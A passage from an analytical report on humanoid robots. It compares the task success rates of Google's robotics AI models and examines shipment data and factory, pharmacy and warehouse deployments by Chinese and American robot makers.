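Google's stronger evidence is that it tested the model on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows and transferring liquids. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from zero with the earlier model to 93 per cent for closing a toolbox, from 29 to 75 per cent for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from zero to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. This is fast progress, but a robot that fails at sweeping about half the time would not be much help in a home.

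Google DeepMind (2026) first reported controlling an entire humanoid only in July, with Gemini Robotics 2. In those tests, the Apollo robot succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Google said that handling objects with several fingers remained challenging.

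An independent laboratory could compare the two countries' models fairly by running them on the same hardware. XR-1 and Gemini Robotics 2 have both controlled pairs of Franka robot arms, so this should be feasible if Google provides access. The laboratory would need to choose tasks that neither developer had seen and let each developer tune its own model.

### Robots in factories and shops

Most humanoids are still not used in factories or warehouses. Counterpoint found that more than 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehousing and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. IDC puts the share in laboratories, classrooms, exhibition venues and government data centres at 69 per cent, down from 83.8 per cent a year earlier.

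TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a very different breakdown, with industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent. "Commercial" may include robots that companies rent out for shows, which would explain much of the gap.

In July, HSBC analysts wrote that the surge in shipments "could be illusionary" and was unlikely to continue for another one to two years without much better AI. Their argument is strongest for robots that developers buy to train other robots, because that demand depends on the training eventually producing something useful. IDC is more confident. In April it expected shipments to exceed 510,000 in 2030, according to *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), and by September it had raised the forecast to more than 750,000.

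China almost certainly supplied most of the 4,000 or so industrial robots. If foreign makers produced 5 per cent of all humanoids and sent every one to a factory or warehouse, Chinese makers would still have supplied more than two-thirds of them. The leading firms are at different stages:

- **AgiBot** has groups of its G2 robots on production lines at the electronics maker Longcheer and the car-parts maker Joyson. It had built 20,000 humanoids by September, many of them for shows and visitor services.
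- **Unitree** is putting more robots into industrial settings, but Wang Xingxing said it was "lagging behind" in applying AI models to real work.
- **Galbot** has robots sorting medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies, according to the company. Its pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan has moved from a trial to regular operation.
- **Figure** sent its newest humanoid to BMW's plant in South Carolina in June. Campbell reports that the previous model helped assemble 30,000 cars there in 2025.
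- **Agility** has deployments with Toyota and the Latin American online retailer Mercado Libre.
- **Tesla** announced the third generation of its Optimus robot in January and wants eventually to make 10 million a year. That is a target, and says nothing about how much work the robots do now.
- **Boston Dynamics** has joined forces with Google DeepMind, which will use data from its robots to improve the Gemini models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up*.

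American firms therefore have real customers too, though they make far fewer robots. Figure's total of 30,000 cars doesn't show how much work a robot did on each car, because the total would be the same whether it placed one part or did ten jobs.

Ethan Qi of Counterpoint says industrial and warehouse use still consists mostly of trials, and the firm expects faster growth in the first half of 2027. Wang Tianmiao, honorary director of Beihang University's Robotics Institute, expects widespread household use to take more than a decade, according to China Daily's *Robotics needs to meet customers' practical demands* (2026). He thinks shops and other commercial sites will come first, because a mistake there rarely injures anyone or stops a production line.

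Until customers publish how much work their robots get done, China's lead in deployment is a lead in the number of robots installed.
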